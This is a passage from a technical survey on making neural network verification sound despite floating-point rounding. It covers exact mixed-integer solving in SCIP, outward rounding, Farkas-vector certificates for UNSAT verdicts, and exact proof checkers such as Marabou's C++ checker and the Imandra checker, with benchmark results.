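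If a variable has no bounds, even a tiny remainder can give a bound of minus infinity, which makes the method useless. This is not a serious problem for network queries with a bounded input region, because the input bounds also bound every node. Similarly, in bound propagation, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower line of a ReLU, so rounding α is harmless as long as the verifier uses the rounded value consistently and calculates the final sum safely.

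### Exact SCIP

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed-integer solver that combines these techniques. Version 10.0 is the first release with an exact mode that users can turn on, though research versions are older. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) used a research version for a problem in combinatorics. That version called the exact linear solver as rarely as possible, which made it faster than a simple search that solved every linear program in rational arithmetic.

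In exact mode, SCIP reads every coefficient as a fraction and simplifies the problem in rational arithmetic before the search. During the search, it solves each linear program in floating point and then makes the bound safe. It first tries Neumaier and Shcherbina's method, called bound-shift. An alternative, project-and-shift, corrects the multipliers to leave no remainder, so it also works with unbounded variables. If these methods fail, SCIP solves the linear program exactly with SoPlex or QSopt_ex.

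SCIP also calls the exact solver at some points where a safe bound may not be enough, for example when the floating-point bound is close to the threshold for discarding a case, or when every integer variable is fixed. In the mixed-integer encoding of a network, fixing every integer variable fixes the state of every ReLU. The solver can't split such a case further, so a loose bound would leave it undecided.

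Other decisions can stay in floating point because errors in them only slow the solver down. One is the choice of the next variable to split on. Another is the search for candidate solutions, because SCIP then rounds the integer variables, fixes them, and solves the remaining linear program exactly. For a network query, this would turn an approximate counterexample into an exact one, provided an exact one exists with the same ReLU states.

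Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with two floating-point versions of SCIP on MIPLIB 2017, a general collection of mixed-integer problems, with a two-hour limit. One floating-point version had the same features as the exact mode, and the other had all of SCIP's usual ones. Of the cases, 350 were solved by at least one of the three versions and 153 by all three. The times and node counts below are geometric means over those 153, where a node is one part of the divided problem.

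| Version | Solved, of 350 | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s | 8,463 |
| Floating point, same features | 235 | 223 s | 3,322 |
| Floating point, all features | 342 | 118 s | 1,273 |

Exact solving took 3.6 times as long as floating-point solving with the same features and needed 2.5 times as many nodes. Most of the slowdown came from this longer search, since the time per node was only about 1.4 times as high. Hojny and colleagues attribute the extra nodes partly to unsafe shortcuts that they had to turn off and partly to the difficulty of finding exactly valid solutions. SCIP must also close the gap between its best solution and its bound completely, whereas a verification query can stop as soon as the bound rules out a violation. The full floating-point version was 6.8 times as fast as the exact one, with a factor of only about 1.9 due to features that the exact mode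 lacks.

SCIP is too large to prove correct, so it can write a certificate for each result in the VIPR format, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced. A VIPR certificate is a list of statements that a small program can check one by one. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) lists the three permitted steps. A step may add up multiples of earlier constraints, combine the results from both halves of a split, or round down a limit when all the coefficients and variables involved are whole numbers. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) extended the certificates to bounds that SCIP derives during the search, even though SCIP computes them with safe rounding instead of fractions.

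The certificates do not cover the simplification before the search. The checker can also contain errors. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) shows that the original checker, viprchk, accepted a forged certificate. A second checker now exists, and its developers have formally proved it correct.

Jia and Rinard noted in their 2020 paper on attacking verifiers that exact and conservative mixed-integer solvers had limited performance and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. Hojny and colleagues report results for exact SCIP only on general problems. Gokavarapu proposes that ordinary solvers export their multipliers as fractions so that an exact checker can confirm each step of a network's verification, and illustrates this with small worked examples. Murray mentions FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming and accounts for rounding in the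 network. Its developers evaluated it only on small networks for images reduced to 7×7 pixels.

### Outward rounding

Interval arithmetic can be sound without fractions if the solver rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The limits may be loose, as for the network that adds and subtracts 2⁵³, but they are valid. Each number still has a fixed length, and the method also works for functions such as the sigmoid, whose values are mostly irrational.

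A solver that uses outward rounding cannot decide every query that an exact solver can. Suppose a network computes y = 3x for x between 0 and 1/3, and the property is that y never exceeds 1. With fractions, the upper limit of y is exactly 1, so the property holds. With outward rounding, the upper limit of x becomes the next floating-point number above 1/3, so the upper limit of y is slightly above 1 and the solver has to answer "unknown". Repeatedly halving the input region doesn't help, because the piece with the largest x values always has the same upper limit.

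The loss from rounding alone is usually tiny in double precision. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds with outward rounding on graphics processors, and found that it lost no proofs to rounding in double precision. In single precision, it proved almost nothing on four of five networks. On a network for handwritten characters with 62 classes, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust fell from 74.46% to 0. Part of this loss arises because GPUPoly's single-precision mode also allows for rounding in a network that runs in single precision. When Murray kept most of that allowance but did the analysis in double precision, the share was 52.13%, so most of the loss on this network came from the verifier's own low precision.

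A solver can also round normally and add a proven limit on the total error. Murray did this for a certifier that needs the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. An earlier version by Tobler and colleagues calculated this factor with fractions by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. Each multiplication roughly doubles the length of the numbers, so they had to shorten them and account for the difference. This still took tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR10 network. With double-precision multiplication and an error limit, Murray needed 19.5 seconds for the whole network, and the results had a relative difference of at most 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Some of this speedup came from choosing the smaller of two matrix products.

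Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, propose building a complete search on outward rounding. Their solver, JET, runs on graphics processors, gives every variable an interval and tightens these intervals in both directions. For example, given x = y + z, it derives limits for x from those of y and z, and limits for y from those of x and z. The negated property can therefore narrow the intervals of earlier layers. JET handles the ReLU directly as a maximum, without a 0/1 variable. If the intervals contain no contradiction, it runs the network on the midpoint of the input box to look for a counterexample. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the box along an input. It abandons boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ and then returns "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere.

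Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine queries from SAT ReLU, the collection of networks built from logic formulas with known answers. They gave every tool five minutes per query and turned off the separate attacks that some verifiers use to find counterexamples.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Undecided or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, graphics card | 0 | 1 | 8 |
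| NeuralSAT, both | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, processor, sound rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics card | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, both | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false UNSAT verdicts. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but they did not trace them to particular operations, so ordinary bugs remain possible. Alpha-beta-CROWN had solved the whole collection correctly in VNN-COMP 2025, using attacks and a mixed-integer solver. PyRAT's sound version ran out of time on the two problems that its graphics card version got wrong. Tsao and Talbot think the sound version is slow because it constantly switches between rounding modes on the processor. PyTorch, the library that PyRAT uses on graphics cards, offers no control over rounding.

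JET's results are weak evidence for its main advantage, because both of its answers were SAT, which a user could confirm by running the network, and it timed out on all the UNSAT queries. Tsao and Talbot suspect two causes for the timeouts. JET breaks every weighted sum into many constraints with three variables each, which makes the problem much larger, and it uses plain intervals, which ignore the relations between nodes. They plan to replace the intervals with a representation that keeps some of these relations, as the linear bounds in GPUPoly do.

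## Certificates that no counterexample exists

A certificate for an UNSAT verdict must show that no input in the region is a counterexample, and a reader should be able to check it without repeating the search. For linear constraints, one list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, is enough. For a network with ReLUs, the certificate needs a record of how the solver divided the query into cases and a Farkas vector for each case in which the search ended.

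### The Farkas lemma

The linear part of a query has the form A·V = 0 with l ≤ V ≤ u. V is the list of variables, each row of A contains the coefficients of one equation, and l and u are the lists of lower and upper bounds. To include a constant, such as a node's bias, one adds a variable whose bounds both equal that constant.

A vector w has one multiplier for each equation. Multiplying every equation by its entry in w and adding the results gives a single equation, w·A·V = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0. Within the bounds, the largest value of its left side is:

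```
(sum of cj·uj over all positive cj) + (sum of cj·lj over all negative cj)
```

By the version of the Farkas lemma that Isac and colleagues (2025) use, the constraints have no solution exactly when some w makes this value negative.

One direction is easy to prove. If w makes the largest value negative, then no V satisfies all the constraints. Such a V would satisfy every equation, so the weighted sum would be 0, but it would also lie within the bounds, so the sum would be negative. A reader of a certificate has to trust only this direction. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a computer-checked proof of the UNSAT case, with the lemma restated for linear polynomials.

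The entries of w may be positive or negative because they multiply equations. Gokavarapu uses another common form, in which all constraints are inequalities A·v ≤ b. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it, so no multiplier may be negative. The variables must also cancel exactly, leaving 0 on the left and a negative number on the right. The bounds are ordinary rows in this form, so they need their own multipliers. Bounds kept separate from the equations don't need multipliers, because the sign of each cⱼ determines which bound to use.

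### Where simplex finds the vector

The other direction of the lemma follows from simplex, which always ends with either a solution or an equation that cannot hold within the bounds. In the example from the section on searching, the variables were s = x + y and t = x − y, with x ≤ 2, s ≥ 4 and t ≥ 1, and the solver stopped at the equation t = 2x − s. The original equations are x + y − s = 0 and x − y − t = 0. Adding them gives 2x − s − t = 0, so w = (1, 1), and the largest value of the left side within the bounds is 2·2 − 4 − 1 = −1. The lack of upper bounds on s and t doesn't matter, because both have negative coefficients.

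The same step works whenever simplex fails. If a basic variable is below its lower bound, the other variables in its equation are at the bounds that make the basic variable as large as possible. Moving the basic variable to the other side gives a sum whose largest value is the variable's current value minus its lower bound, which is negative. If the variable is above its upper bound, the solver multiplies the equation by −1.

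The solver can read the multipliers directly from the failing equation. In the example, s occurs only in the first original equation and t only in the second, each with coefficient −1. Both still have coefficient −1 in the sum 2x − s − t, so each equation must have multiplier 1. Isac and colleagues prove that this works for any table in which each equation initially has a variable that appears in no other equation. If the constraints are rational, so is the vector of multipliers, because pivoting uses only the four basic arithmetic operations.

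### Refuting the toy network

The toy query has two ReLUs in sequence, with x1 between 2 and 3, x2 between −1 and 1, and y between 0.25 and 0.5. In their 2022 paper, Isac and colleagues refute it with two case splits, adding an equation whenever a ReLU becomes active:

```
e1:  x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
e2:  −2·f1 − b2 = 0
e3:  f2 − y = 0
e4:  b1 − f1 = 0      (only if the first ReLU is active)
e5:  b2 − f2 = 0      (only if the second ReLU is active)
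```

Three cases are enough, each with its own vector:

| Case | w | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | (−1, 0, 0) | −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0 | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First active, second inactive | (0, 0, 1, 0) | f2 − y = 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Both active | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0 | −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

If the first ReLU is inactive, b1 is at most 0, but x1 − x2 is at least 1. If the second ReLU is inactive, f2 is 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25. Isac and colleagues store only the name f2 for this case, because their query already includes the bound f2 ≥ 0.25, which contradicts f2 = 0 without any equation.

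If both are active, the vector takes −2 times e1, once e2 and −2 times e4:

```
−2·e1:   −2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·b1
   e2:                              − 2·f1 − b2
−2·e4:                  − 2·b1     + 2·f1
sum:     −2·x1 + 2·x2                      − b2
```

The variables b1 and f1 cancel. Since the second ReLU is active, b2 is at least 0, so the sum is at most −2.

The query in the 2022 paper also limits b1 to between −0.5 and 0.5. This limit does not follow from the network, where b1 is always at least 1 in this input region. With the limit, the vector (−1, 0, 0) would refute the query before any split, since −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. A checker would correctly accept this certificate, but the certificate would prove nothing about the network. The three vectors in the table do not use the extra limit, so they refute the original query as well. A certificate shows only that certain constraints have no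 solution, and someone still has to confirm that those constraints describe the network.

### Why the leaves prove the whole query

A proof tree records the splits and puts a vector at each end point, or leaf:

```
query
├── first ReLU inactive:         (−1, 0, 0)
└── first ReLU active
    ├── second ReLU inactive:    (0, 0, 1, 0)
    └── second ReLU active:      (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0)
```

Suppose a counterexample existed. Running the network on it would give b1 a value that is at least 0 or at most 0, so the run would satisfy the constraints of at least one branch. The same holds at every later split. Following these branches down the tree would lead to a leaf whose constraints the run satisfies, but the vector at that leaf proves that those constraints have no solution. The query therefore has no counterexample.

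If b1 is exactly 0, the run fits both branches, but the proof is still valid because it only requires every run to fit at least one. The split rule in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* requires that the branches do not overlap, which a proof of UNSAT does not need. Splits that halve the input box work the same way as splits on ReLUs. A missing branch would invalidate the whole proof, so a checker has to confirm the structure of the tree as well as the vectors.

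A tree with k two-way splits has k + 1 leaves. There are four combinations of ReLU states, but the toy tree has only three leaves because the first vector covers both states of the second ReLU.

### One vector for each bound

Between splits, a solver may tighten bounds thousands of times, and the final contradiction may depend on a long chain of tightened bounds. Storing a separate proof for every step would take a lot of memory, much of it for bounds that play no part in the contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector records how to derive its bound directly from the ground bounds, the bounds set by the query or by a split.

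All vectors start as zeros. When the solver uses an equation xᵢ = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ to lower the upper bound of xᵢ, it also updates the vector:

```
up(xi) = (sum of cj·up(xj) over all positive cj)
       + (sum of cj·low(xj) over all negative cj)
       + (the vector that gives this equation)
```

The rule for lower bounds is the same with "up" and "low" exchanged. In the case where both toy ReLUs are active, the solver takes three steps:

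| Equation | New bound | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | low(b1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| e4 | f1 ≥ 1 | low(f1) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| e2 | b2 ≤ −2 | up(b2) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), which is −2 times low(f1) plus the vector for e2 |

The split requires b2 ≥ 0, so the lower bound of b2 now exceeds its upper bound. Whenever this happens to a variable, subtracting its "low" vector from its "up" vector gives a Farkas vector. The bound b2 ≥ 0 is a ground bound with a vector of zeros, so the subtraction gives the vector from the table of cases.

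An ACAS Xu network with auxiliary variables has 910 variables, not counting constants, and 605 equations. Two vectors per variable, each with one entry per equation, contain about 1.1 million entries in total, or 9 MB in double precision. This size stays the same however many times the solver tightens the bounds.

After a split, the new bounds become ground bounds and their vectors return to zero. The other vectors stay valid because a split can only tighten the ground bounds, and they may then prove tighter bounds. For example, if x ≤ 4 and z ≥ 1, a vector that gives y = x − z proves y ≤ 3. If a split then lowers the upper bound on x to 2, the same vector proves y ≤ 1.

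### Deductions that use the ReLU

A Farkas vector can only combine linear constraints, but solvers also use the ReLU itself to tighten bounds. For example, if a ReLU's input b is at most 0, its output f must be 0. No Farkas vector can prove this from the linear constraints f ≥ 0, a = f − b and a ≥ 0, because b = −1, f = 1 and a = 2 satisfies them all.

Isac and colleagues record such a deduction as a lemma. The lemma contains the starting bound, a vector that proves it, the rule the solver applied, and the new bound, which later vectors may use as a ground bound. The checker must already contain the permitted rules. The 2022 paper lists five for the ReLU. Two of them become linear if the query contains the auxiliary variable a, since a ≥ 0 means f ≥ b.

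| Known bound | New bound | Linear with the auxiliary variable? |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ c, with c > 0 | b ≥ c | no |
| b ≥ c, with c > 0 | f ≥ c | yes |
| f ≤ c | b ≤ c | yes |
| b ≤ c, with c ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | no |
| b ≤ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ c | no |

With one lemma, the toy query needs no splits. The auxiliary equations e4 and e5 are f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 and f2 − b2 − a2 = 0, which hold in every case. The vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·a1 − b2 = 0, so b2 ≤ −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The fourth rule then gives f2 ≤ 0. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) gives f2 − y = 0, which cannot hold because the left side is at most −0.25.

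Without the lemma, at least one split is necessary. The values x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = f1 = 1, a1 = 0, b2 = −2, f2 = y = 0.25 and a2 = 2.25 satisfy all the linear constraints but violate the second ReLU. By the easy direction of the Farkas lemma, no vector can refute the query at the root.

The proof of one lemma may use the bounds from others. Isac and colleagues number the lemmas in the order the solver found them and let each proof use only earlier ones, so that no two lemmas can justify each other. A lemma holds only at its own node of the tree and below, since its proof may depend on the splits above it. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lemmas account for most of a proof's size and most of the work of checking it.

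### Exact proofs from floating-point vectors

Marabou, the verifier that Isac and colleagues extended, computes its vectors in floating point, so their entries contain rounding errors. But the easy direction of the lemma holds for every w, however the solver found it. A checker can therefore read each entry as an exact fraction, recompute w·A from the original equations, and calculate the largest value without rounding. If that value is negative, the vector is an exact proof.

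Rounding errors usually leave small coefficients on variables that should have cancelled. Suppose a solver returned (−2, 1, 0, −2.001, 0) for the case where both toy ReLUs are active. The combined equation would then be:

```
−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 0.001·b1 + 0.001·f1 = 0
```

In this case b1 is at least 0 and f1 is at most 4, so the two extra terms add at most 0.004, which makes the largest value −1.996 instead of −2. The vector would still be a valid proof if its fourth entry were as low as −2.49.

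A leftover coefficient r on a variable between l and u adds at most the larger of r·l and r·u, as in Neumaier and Shcherbina's method for safe bounds. If 900 variables between −1,000 and 1,000 each had a leftover coefficient of 10⁻¹², they would add at most 9 × 10⁻⁷ in total.

A checker for the inequality form, such as Gokavarapu's, is stricter because it requires the variables to cancel exactly. For example, the constraints 3x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1 contradict each other, and the multipliers 1/3 and 1 prove it. Double precision rounds 1/3 down slightly, so a tiny multiple of x remains and the checker rejects the multipliers. Multiplying both by 3 before rounding would give 1 and 3, which are exact. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) notes that certificates for problems with equality constraints generally can't be represented exactly in floating point,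 but that a narrow interval guaranteed to contain a certificate is enough for a proof.

The addition can also use floating point if every rounding step loosens the resulting inequality. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* first replaces slightly negative multipliers with 0. As it adds the inequalities, it rounds a variable's coefficient down if the variable is never negative and up if the variable is never positive. It also rounds the right side up. If a variable can have either sign, the method rounds its coefficient up and increases the right side enough to compensate, which requires an upper bound on the variable. Hojny and colleagues report that exact SCIP uses this method to learn constraints from discarded cases.

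### When a vector fails, and how to repair it

As with safe bounds, a leftover coefficient of the wrong sign on an unbounded variable makes the vector useless. Neumaier and Shcherbina's *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* therefore guarantees its results only for variables with "bounds of reasonable size". Steffy and Wolter's *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a test set of 59 mixed-integer problems, 31 of which lacked a bound on at least one variable. In a network query, the input region implies the missing bounds, but these need proofs too, unless the checker computes them itself.

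Vectors also fail when the margin, which is how far the largest value lies below 0, is too small. If the toy region allowed x2 to reach 2 − 10⁻¹², the exact vector for two active ReLUs would give −2 × 10⁻¹². If the fourth entry were too low by 10⁻¹², the leftover terms could add 4 × 10⁻¹², making the result positive. Scaling up the vector wouldn't help, because the leftover coefficients would grow by the same factor as the margin.

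Sometimes a proof has no margin. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, two ReLUs compute z1 = ReLU(x1 − 3/4) and z2 = ReLU(x2 − 3/4), and the property is z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2. The triangle relaxation gives z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4. Adding these and using x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 proves the property, but the sum reaches exactly 1/2 when both inputs are 1. A counterexample would need z1 + z2 > 1/2, and combining this strict inequality with the others gives the contradiction 0 > 0. Even a tiny error in a multiplier can push the proven limit above 1/2, so this proof may require exact multipliers.

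If the error is small, rounding the multipliers to simple fractions may repair the vector. SoPlex rounds solution values in the same way. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) uses continued fractions to find such fractions.

Steffy and Wolter developed the project-and-shift method, which exact SCIP uses for safe bounds. It calculates the leftover coefficients exactly and solves a system of linear equations for a correction that removes them. Factorising the system's matrix is the slow part, but it happens only once, before the search. If the correction makes some multipliers negative, the method makes them non-negative again by mixing in just enough of a known exact solution that is strictly positive wherever the correction can act. This can weaken the bound, but the method does not require bounds on the variables. The conditions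 for the method held in 57 of the 59 test problems, whereas only 28 had bounds on every variable.

A solver can also recompute the vector exactly from the final basis if the floating-point calculation ended with the right one. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough digits and suitable tolerances, floating-point simplex makes the same pivots as exact simplex and so ends with the same basis. The precision required depends on the problem. Like QSopt_ex, the paper's solver increases precision as needed and certifies the result in fractions.

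The last resort is to solve the leaf again with an exact solver. Isac and colleagues tested their method on 113 UNSAT queries about ACAS Xu networks, whose proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The Farkas vectors failed at only 77 leaves, 55 of which belonged to a single query. The SMT solver cvc5 proved each of the 77 cases UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts there were correct despite the faulty proofs. If any case had been SAT, no repair could have succeeded, because no Farkas vector would exist.

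### How large a proof can be

To check a leaf, the checker multiplies each nonzero entry of w by the coefficients of the corresponding equation, adds up the results and substitutes the bounds, so the work depends mainly on the number of nonzero coefficients. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, and the other terms in its equations add about 1,200 coefficients. Checking one leaf therefore takes about as many multiplications as running the network once. If every entry is nonzero, a vector for all 605 equations takes just under 5 KB in double precision.

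Gokavarapu proves that if a system of inequalities in d variables has no solution, some certificate has at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, regardless of the number of inequalities. The multipliers can be scaled to sum to 1, so they satisfy d + 1 equations, one for the cancellation of each variable and one for the sum. A linear program can then minimize the right side of the combined inequality over all such lists of multipliers. Some corner of the feasible region attains this minimum, and at most d + 1 multipliers are nonzero there.

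The limit is sometimes reached. The constraints z1 ≤ 1/8, z2 ≤ 1/8 and z1 + z2 ≥ 1/3 have two variables and no common solution. With the third written as −z1 − z2 ≤ −1/3, the multipliers (1, 1, 1) give 0 ≤ 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/3 = −1/12, which is false. If any one constraint is removed, the other two have a solution, so every certificate needs all three.

For ACAS Xu, the bound d + 1 is 911, which does not help because the original vector has only 605 entries. The bound is more useful when a solver has added thousands of inequalities during the search. However, finding the short vector requires solving another linear program, and the entries of the short vector may be fractions with more digits than those of the original.

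The number of leaves is a more serious problem. If the solver has to split on every ReLU in every branch, a network with n ReLUs requires 2ⁿ leaves. Most trees are far smaller. The 113 ACAS Xu proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves, although each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. With one full vector per leaf, a proof of that average size takes about 63 MB, not counting lemmas.

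Lemmas can make the tree smaller, as in the toy example, but probably no proof format can keep every proof short. Verification is NP-complete, so every SAT query has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such evidence. If every UNSAT query also had a proof of polynomial length that could be checked in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class. Isac and colleagues point out that finding such proofs would settle the major open question of whether the two classes are equal. Most computer scientists expect them to differ. If they do, then in any format with a polynomial-time checker, no polynomial in the size of the query can bound the length of every UNSAT proof.

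## Programs that check certificates exactly

A checker for UNSAT certificates takes a query and its proof tree and tests whether the tree proves that no counterexample exists. The verifier has already done the search, so the checker needs neither simplex nor a strategy for choosing splits. It can be much shorter than a verifier, and exact arithmetic is practical. Users no longer have to trust the verifier, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains, but they do have to trust the checker.

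### From the root to the leaves

At the root, the checker confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLUs in the proof are those of the query. It then works down the tree with a list of the current bounds. If each ReLU has an auxiliary variable a = f − b, the rest of the procedure takes only a few lines:

```
check(tree, bounds):
  if the tree is a leaf with vector w:
      combine the equations with w
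      pass if the largest value within the bounds is below 0
  if the tree splits on a ReLU with variables b, f and a:
      fail if the query contains no such ReLU
      pass if check(left,  bounds with b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0)
          and check(right, bounds with b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0)
  if the tree splits on a variable x at the value k:
      pass if check(left,  bounds with x ≤ k)
          and check(right, bounds with x ≥ k)
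```

The checker has to look up each ReLU in the query because a faulty or forged tree could contain an invented one. If the network had no ReLU with input x1 and output y but the tree split on one, the two branches would cover only runs in which y equals ReLU(x1), and the checker would miss any counterexample elsewhere. For a split on a single variable, the tree stores only the variable and k, and the checker works out both bounds itself. The format therefore cannot express a split with a gap, such as x ≤ 0 on one side and x ≥ 0.5 on the other.

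If the tree contains lemmas, the checker also tests each lemma's vector and confirms that the new bound follows from the old one by a permitted rule.

None of these steps requires division, as Isac and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper. Every denominator therefore stays a power of two, so the checker can add fractions without searching for common divisors, and the numbers should normally stay much shorter than in exact simplex.

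### Checking a counterexample

A SAT verdict needs only a short check. The checker converts the input to fractions, confirms that it lies in the input region, computes the network layer by layer without rounding, and checks whether the exact outputs satisfy the negated property. It can ignore the hidden values that the solver reports, because the input determines them.

Suppose the region allows inputs up to 0.1, and the solver returns the double-precision number nearest to 0.1. That number is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ larger than 1/10, so the input lies just outside the region and the checker rejects it. Replacing it with exactly 1/10 and running the network again usually resolves the problem.

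Other inputs fail the check because their exact output narrowly satisfies the property. A failed check doesn't prove UNSAT, since a real counterexample may exist nearby. To look for one, a solver can keep the ReLU states of the rejected input and solve the remaining linear problem exactly, much as exact SCIP does with its candidate solutions.

### What users still have to trust

Even after a successful check, users still have to trust the program that turned the ONNX file into constraints and the person who wrote and negated the property.

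Preprocessing is a less obvious gap, because Marabou simplifies each query before the search and starts recording the proof only after that simplification. The root of the tree therefore contains the simplified query, and a mistake in the simplification leads to a correct proof about the wrong constraints. When preprocessing alone yields UNSAT, Marabou produces no proof. PICID, which builds on Marabou, has the same gap. Isac and colleagues note that proofs for preprocessing have long been a challenge for SMT solvers too.

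The checker and its compiler may also contain errors. A formal proof that the checker is correct reduces this risk, but then users have to trust the theorem prover that accepted the proof.

### Marabou's own checker

Isac and colleagues wrote the first checker for such proof trees in 2022, together with the proof-producing version of Marabou. It is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. In the ACAS Xu tests mentioned earlier, Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of 180 queries (four properties on each of the 45 networks). The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the resulting proofs. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries and rejected one to three leaves for each of another 15. The remaining query had 55 rejected leaves, and Isac and colleagues suspect that it has numerical problems of its own, such as very small coefficients.

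SMT solvers do badly on whole networks, but the problems at the failed leaves were much simpler, and cvc5 solved them all quickly. If the solver also produces a proof, it can replace the faulty vector in the tree.

Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. The full overhead is probably higher, because the experiments ran without several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which did not yet support proofs. Checking the proofs took less time than solving, "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean it took either one third or two thirds of the solving time.

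This checker rounds, so the leaves it accepted are not exact proofs. It could calculate a slightly negative number for a largest value that is really 0. The risk is small because the checker calculates each leaf directly from the original equations, so errors cannot build up as they do over thousands of pivots. Most of the accepted leaves would probably pass an exact check.

### A checker with a proof of its own

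Imandra combines a programming language, based on a subset of OCaml, with an interactive theorem prover for proving statements about programs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* presents a checker that runs in Imandra and calculates with exact fractions. Its developers also used Imandra to prove that the checker is sound. The proof applies to the code that runs, so nobody has to translate a verified design into another language. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

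The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof follows the program's recursion, using the easy direction of the Farkas lemma for leaves and, for splits, the fact that every solution fits at least one branch. The developers also had to prove that the lists of bounds and coefficients keep matching lengths at each step.

They compared the new checker with Marabou's C++ checker on two sets of UNSAT queries, one for a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths and one for a network that steers a robot. The times are averages per query.

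| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Queries | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The reported slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times compares checking in Imandra with solving in Marabou. Imandra took roughly 900 times as long as the C++ checker for robot navigation and 8,000 times as long for collision avoidance.

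The developers suspect that both exact arithmetic and their use of lists slowed the checker down, but they did not measure the two effects separately. The lists may well cause most of the slowdown. The checker turns every bound into a list with one coefficient per variable, nearly all of them 0. For an ACAS Xu network with auxiliary variables, the 1,820 bounds would become about 1.7 million coefficients, although the network's equations have only about 14,000 nonzero ones. To reach the 500th entry of a list, a program must also step through the first 499. The numbers at a leaf are fairly short, so exact arithmetic alone seems unlikely to make the checker thousands of times slower.

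The developers tested only proofs under 5 MB, which are small compared with the roughly 63 MB estimated earlier for an average ACAS Xu proof. This limit excluded 17 of the collision avoidance queries and 33 of the navigation queries. Marabou also ran without the lemmas that use the ReLU, although those lemmas are important for larger networks. The Imandra checker can process them, but its developers had not yet proved that part of the checker sound.

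### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Many lemmas are not used to derive any contradiction. Isac and colleagues' 2025 paper on proof minimization describes a method that removes these lemmas while the verifier is running. The method traces each contradiction back through the bounds it uses, as PICID does to form its clauses. Once the verifier finishes a part of the tree, the method deletes the lemmas there that no proof has used.

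A further step removes lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose the largest value at a leaf is −2, and replacing a lemma's bound with the original, looser bound would raise it to −1. The value is still negative, so the contradiction holds and the leaf doesn't need the lemma. The basic version starts with the lemmas that have the smallest effect on the largest value. The global version starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of them may make many others unnecessary.

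The table shows the results for the 180 ACAS Xu queries, with limits of five hours and 16 GB of memory per query. The number of vectors includes both leaves and lemmas. Vector counts and times are averages over the queries that all versions solved.

| Version | Vectors | Solving | Checking | UNSAT queries solved | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimization | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s | 82 | 57 |
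| Tracing lemmas only | 59,231 | 300 s | 9 s | 107 | 0 |
| Basic further step | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s | 104 | 11 |
| Global further step | 53,145 | 288 s | 8 s | 96 | 20 |

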